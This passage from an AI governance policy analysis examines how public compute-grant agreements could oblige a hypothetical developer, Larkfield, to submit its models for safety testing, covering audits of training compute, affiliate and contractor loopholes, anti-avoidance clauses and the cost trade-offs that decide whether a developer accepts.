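Auditors could check the private figures using two EU methods. The first is the formula used for B, which relies on the size of the model and its training data. The second multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. If Larkfield reported 2,000 chips running for 60 days at 40% of a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run would come to roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than half of what B's size and data imply, so the auditors would ask where the rest of the training took place.

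Even honest estimates are imprecise, and the EU allows a 30% margin of error. If Larkfield's figure for B's private training could be wrong by that much, the public share could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%. A contract with a 10% minimum would therefore have to specify which figure to use. Another advantage of setting the minimum in public GPU hours is that the operator can measure them exactly.

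A more basic weakness of audits is that Larkfield has to show the auditors how it made a private model to prove that the model isn't a student of A. Thorough checks under a model-level term could therefore require a developer to open the records of all its models, even though testers would examine only some of the models. Larkfield might object to this almost as much as to a developer-level term, particularly if its training data is its main trade secret. A programme could ask for a signed list first and inspect records only where something looked wrong, but it would then probably miss a run that Larkfield left off the list.

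### Affiliates and contractors

The usual way to handle F is to define the recipient to include companies under common control, as the CHIPS rules and California's SB 53 do for some purposes. The derivative-model clause needs the same extension. Otherwise, Larkfield could send A's outputs to Larkfield Health, which could train a student model on them outside the agreement.

A promise by Larkfield might not be enough to give testers access to F. A company can usually give orders to its subsidiaries, but not to its parent or sister companies. The programme would need the parent's signature, or a term that lets it withdraw Larkfield's compute if an affiliate refuses. An affiliate rule also has to leave some companies out. If three investors each owned a third of Larkfield Health, perhaps none of them would control it, and F would again fall outside the agreement.

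Contractors create a similar gap, because Larkfield could pay an unrelated firm to train a model and then sell it as its own. The EU guidelines treat a company as the provider if it has a model developed on its behalf and puts it on the market. For disputes over who modified a model, they suggest looking at who controls the weights. A compute agreement could cover models made "by or for" the recipient and use control of the weights to settle doubtful cases.

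### A general anti-avoidance term

Drafters can't foresee every arrangement. Tax laws often deal with this through a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets officials disregard an arrangement if its main purpose was to avoid tax. Similarly, a compute agreement could cover any model whose training the recipient arranged mainly to avoid testing.

This might bring in B if the model-level term is badly written, or D if Larkfield delayed its plans on purpose. It could also apply to E, but only with unusual evidence. For example, an internal message might show that Larkfield had intended to train E on the public machines and A on its own, but swapped them because E might fail a safety test. That swap would be avoidance, but one made because the private cluster had faster connections between its chips would not.

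The weakness is that both messages could be true, and a careful company would write down only the second. A vague clause could also worry developers who had done nothing wrong, and US courts might ask whether the recipient could have understood what it was accepting. The agreement could reduce these problems by listing safe cases, such as work that began before the application, and by making testing the only consequence of a first dispute. If officials first disputed Larkfield's motives over this model, the company would have to submit it for testing but would not have to repay $20 million.

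The clause works best as a supplement to clear definitions. If officials know from the start that they want to test models distilled from supported ones, writing that into the definitions is much easier than proving later why a company distilled a model.

### Whether the developer would accept

The developer-level term has looked the most effective so far because it covers five of the six models, and an affiliate rule would add the sixth. But Larkfield can refuse the compute. Suppose the award is worth $20 million to Larkfield and each model costs $3 million to test, including engineers' time, secure access for testers and delays to releases.

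A developer that considers only these sums will accept if the compute is worth at least the cost per model times the number of models. Larkfield makes five models itself, so a developer-level term costs it $15 million and it gains $5 million by accepting. An affiliate rule would add the five models made by Larkfield Health and raise the cost to $30 million, so Larkfield would refuse, and the testers would see none of the models. Under the plain model-level term, it would have submitted A at a cost of $3 million.

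A wider term can therefore lead to fewer tests. Suppose a programme makes the same offer to six developers, one with five models and five with ten each, and each would use the compute for one model. If only the smallest developer accepts a developer-level term, the programme gets five tests. If all six accept a model-level term, it gets six. The five tests might still be more useful because they include private models, whereas the six would cover only the models developers chose to put on the public machines. The programme could also offer the refused compute to other developers, and if enough small ones were waiting, the wider term might produce more tests.

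The result depends heavily on the figures. The next table gives the largest number of models a developer could submit without losing money on the agreement.

| Value of the compute | Testing costs $1 million a model | $3 million | $6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5 models | 1 model | None |
| $20 million | 20 models | 6 models | 3 models |
| $40 million | 40 models | 13 models | 6 models |

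With a $5 million award and tests costing $6 million each, the developer would refuse even a model-level term. If tests were cheap, almost any developer would accept a developer-level term. Cutting the cost of testing by two thirds has more effect than doubling the award.

The cost per model may also fall as testers examine more models. If secure access is a one-off expense of $2 million and each model then costs $1 million to test, testing all ten costs $12 million and Larkfield accepts. This is plausible for models that share the same software, but less so for a chatbot and a biology model that need different specialists.

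The government could pay part of the bill. To persuade a developer with ten models, it would need to provide another $10 million, either as extra compute or as $1 million towards each test. If it had to make the same offer to every developer, paying per test would cost less, because a developer with five models would receive $5 million instead of $10 million.

The compute may also be worth more or less to a developer than its rental price. A large company with idle chips would gain little from ten million more hours, while a startup that can't find enough chips to rent might value them at more than $20 million. The same offer could therefore attract the startup but not the large company, even if both had five models.

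Some models also cost more to reveal than others. Suppose Larkfield thinks that letting outsiders examine D would put a valuable secret at risk, and counts the total cost of that test as $10 million. Testing its own five models would then cost $22 million, and Larkfield would refuse the developer-level term because of D alone. If the secret is a powerful new ability, D may be the model that officials most want to test.

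### Exempting minor models

A risk threshold could make a wide term more acceptable. Suppose only four of the ten models at Larkfield and its sister company are capable enough to raise safety concerns. A term covering both companies but exempting the other six models would cost $12 million, and Larkfield would accept it. Testers would examine four models, compared with one under the model-level term and none under the full affiliate rule. If Larkfield had to spend $100,000 justifying each exemption, the total would rise only to $12.6 million.

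Setting the threshold is awkward because officials don't know Larkfield's real costs. Larkfield would accept an $18 million bill if six models were above the threshold, but would refuse a $21 million bill for seven. It would have a reason to claim that each test cost $5 million, in the hope of exempting two more models.

A threshold based on training compute could vary by subject. Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in 2025, required reports on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. A compute agreement could likewise exempt a medium-sized translation model while covering a much smaller biology model such as D.

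But a single compute threshold could exempt C even if it inherited most of A's skill at something dangerous. If A took 10²⁵ operations and C needed a tenth as many, C would fall below a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement could apply the threshold to the whole family, so that a student counts as high-risk when its teacher does. Larkfield could then ask for an exemption if C turned out to be harmless.

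The EU has a procedure for such requests. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations can argue that it lacks the abilities of the most advanced models. Under the guidelines, the developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the request. The developer can't rely on its safeguards, because a model with good safeguards may still have dangerous abilities. Larkfield could follow the same procedure for C, although it would gain little if the tests finished before the programme replied.

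A limit on the number of tests would reduce the cost without requiring anyone to agree on which models are minor. The agreement could let testers choose any three models from a complete list. At $3 million each, Larkfield would pay $9 million whether the list had five models or ten. Even if it expected testers to choose D, which would cost $10 million, the total would be $16 million and it would still accept. But the testers would have to rely on Larkfield's descriptions to choose, and they might pass over a dangerous model with a dull description.
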